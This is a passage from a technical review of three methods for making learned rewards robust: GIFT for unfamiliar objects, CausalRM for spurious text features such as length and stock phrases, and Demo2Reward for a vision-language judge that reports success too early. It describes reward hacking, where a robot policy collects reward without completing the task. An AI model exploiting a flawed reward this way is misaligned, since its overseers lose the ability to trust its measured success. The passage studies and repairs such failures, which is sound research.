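A reward may work well with the objects in its training data but give arbitrary scores to new ones. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) leaves the reward unchanged and translates the new scene into familiar objects. First, a language model compares demonstrations with unwanted behaviour in the same scenes and describes the likely intent, such as "pack art supplies". When new objects appear, the model classifies each one as relevant or irrelevant to that intent. Modelling clay is then treated like the paintbrush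 from the demonstrations, while a toothbrush is treated as a distractor, even though its name and shape are similar to the paintbrush's. The original reward then scores the translated trajectory.

The researchers compared GIFT with methods that matched objects by their appearance, by their descriptions, or with a language model that wasn't given the intent. They used four simulated tasks and more than 50 unfamiliar objects, and measured how often the correct trajectory in a pair scored higher under the reward. GIFT improved on the next-best method by 7% in the two simpler tasks (carrying a mug and sweeping up a spill) and by 20% in the other two (packing a backpack and filling a drawer). Without the intent, the language model often discarded objects that mattered. In tests with a real robot arm, GIFT also gave the highest scores to packing the clay and to storing a phone as a valuable item.

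A mistaken intent would make GIFT's translation wrong, and the method doesn't yet estimate its own uncertainty. If the language model classified a tablet as a distractor, for example, the robot might carry coffee over it. GIFT also needs a written description of every object, and Amin and colleagues supplied these without the errors that a camera system would make. The translation changes objects' identities but not their positions, so it wouldn't remove a penalty for going near 0.30 metres.

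### Separating causes from correlates in text

Reward models for language models have to deal with features such as length and flattery. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, try to separate these from the features that determine people's choices, without a list of either. Their method, CausalRM, starts with the list of numbers h that a language model computes for a question and its answer. An encoder divides the information in h between a causal part and a non-causal part, and training combines four goals:

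- The reward depends only on the causal part and has to predict people's preferences.
- A penalty limits how much information the causal part keeps.
- A decoder has to reconstruct h from both parts, so the other information needs a place in the non-causal part.
- An adversary tries to predict the preferred answer from the non-causal part. Training improves the adversary but reverses its gradient before it reaches the encoder, so the encoder changes in the direction that makes the adversary's predictions worse.

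The table compares the method with a standard reward model. "New data" means datasets that the researchers did not use for training.

| Measure | Standard | CausalRM |
|---|---|---|
| Reward accuracy, mathematics | 67.9% | 70.1% |
| Reward accuracy, mathematics, new data | 83.0% | 85.6% |
| Reward accuracy, dialogue | 70.6% | 72.3% |
| Reward accuracy, dialogue, new data | 59.7% | 62.3% |
| Correct answers after training on the reward | 67.8% | 74.0% |
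| Correct answers after training on the reward, new data | 83.1% | 89.6% |

Reward accuracy improved modestly, but the trained policies improved more. CausalRM's scores barely changed with the length of a mathematical solution, whereas the other models tended to penalise longer solutions.

To test a spurious feature directly, the researchers put "Sure, here is the response:" before 80% of the preferred answers and 20% of the rejected ones in the training data. In the test data, they put it before 30% of each. The standard model's accuracy fell from 70.6% to 59.2%, while CausalRM's fell only from 72.3% to 70.6%.

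This is a good result, but the training goals don't distinguish causes from other predictive features. A phrase that predicts people's choices would help the adversary, so the adversary's reversed gradient pushes the phrase out of the non-causal part. Only the limit on information discourages the causal part from keeping it. The data also helped, because the phrase appeared in the preferred answer alone in only 0.8 · 0.8 = 64% of the pairs. In the other 36%, it appeared in both answers, in neither, or only in the rejected one, so the model needed other features to explain the choice.

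An engineer could attach the same encoder to a robot reward model that learns from video comparisons, but Yang and colleagues tested it only on text, and robot data may lack the helpful 36%. If the laptop never moved, the recordings fit a reward based on the laptop and one based on its location equally well. CausalRM doesn't use reasons or scene edits, which could distinguish the two. A feature's relevance can also change during a robot's task, as with the remembered position of a cup in a closed cupboard, so a robot version would have to separate the features differently at different times.

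### Rewriting the prompt

In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) used a general vision-language model as the reward for a simulated robot that had to put a nut on a peg. At every step, the model judged whether the robot had completed the task, and it often reported success too early. During training, the robot collected more and more of this reward but never completed the task.

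Their repair, Demo2Reward, changes only the wording of the question. The researchers recorded three successful demonstrations per simulated task and marked the frames in which the robot had finished. They cut each demonstration off after every frame, which produced many short clips with known answers. A second vision-language model looked at the mistakes and rewrote the prompt, and the program kept the new version if it improved this score:

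share of unfinished clips recognised + 0.01 · share of successful clips recognised.

Because the factor is small, false alarms lower the score far more than missed successes do. For placing a can, the score rose from 0.739 + 0.01 · 1 = 0.749 to 1 + 0.01 · 0.688 = 1.007. But a prompt that made the model always answer "no" would score exactly 1, and searches that found such a prompt rarely went on to find a better one. The researchers therefore ran ten searches and kept the best result.

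| Task | False alarms, before → after | Successes recognised, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Placing a can | 26.1% → 0% | 100% → 68.8% |
| Putting a round nut on a peg | 5.3% → 0% | 0.6% → 14.9% |
| Pulling a box with a stick | 0% → 0% | 0% → 41.3% |
| Putting a square nut on a peg | 1.4% → 0% | 33.3% → 6.7% |

These figures come from the same demonstrations that guided the search, so they don't show how often false alarms occur in new situations. The trained robots' success rates are better evidence, and in the simulated tasks the new prompts raised them by up to 40%. Policies for the square nut improved even though the new prompt detected few successes, which suggests that false alarms do more harm than missed rewards. When a real arm was trained to put a lid on a pot, its success rate after about 100 episodes was 20% higher with the new prompt than with the original, and about as high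 as with a hand-written reward.

Some of the new prompts contain spurious features of their own. One prompt for pushing a mug under a coffee machine requires a small green dot near the spout, so a correctly placed mug would fail without it. Another, for closing a box with its cover, requires that the robot has lifted the box and that a green dot is visible on top, but doesn't mention the cover. Robots trained with the different prompts for these tasks reached similar success rates, so the odd criteria did no obvious harm there. Gumbsch and colleagues warn that a prompt may fit the demonstrations too closely and fail if the view changes.

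All the clips also come from successful demonstrations, so they show unfinished attempts at the right task but never a robot completing the action with the wrong object. Demo2Reward can therefore correct a model that signals success too early, but the search would not reveal that a model confuses two drawers.

### Choosing a repair

The table also includes scene edits, re-rendered images and averages over several reward networks, which earlier sections described.

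| Repair | What it needs | Error it addresses | Can still fail if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene edits | People who move real or virtual objects, and a list of object types | A place that stands in for an object | Two objects never move relative to each other |
| Reasons (ReCouPLe) | Comparisons, reliable explanations and several related tasks | A spurious feature such as colour | The stated reason is wrong |
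| Targeted demonstrations | A list of features, a simulator and extra demonstrations | A feature that people neglected | The feature never varied |
| Fewer inputs or relative positions | Knowledge of which inputs matter | Irrelevant inputs and fixed coordinates | The removed input was needed |
| State-only reward | Demonstrations and an environment to practise in | Shaping that depends on old dynamics | The true reward depends on actions or history |
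| GIFT | Demonstrations and descriptions of all objects | Arbitrary scores for unfamiliar objects | The inferred intent is wrong |
| Re-rendered images | A simulator that tracks every object | Reward for moving the wrong object | The task requires moving an unnamed object |
| Average of several networks | Extra computing, but no new labels | Errors that differ between networks | All the networks share the error |
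| CausalRM | Comparisons of answers | Length and stock phrases in text | The spurious feature always accompanies the preferred answer |
| Demo2Reward | A few demonstrations with success labels | Reports of success that come too early | The demonstrations contain no example of the failure |
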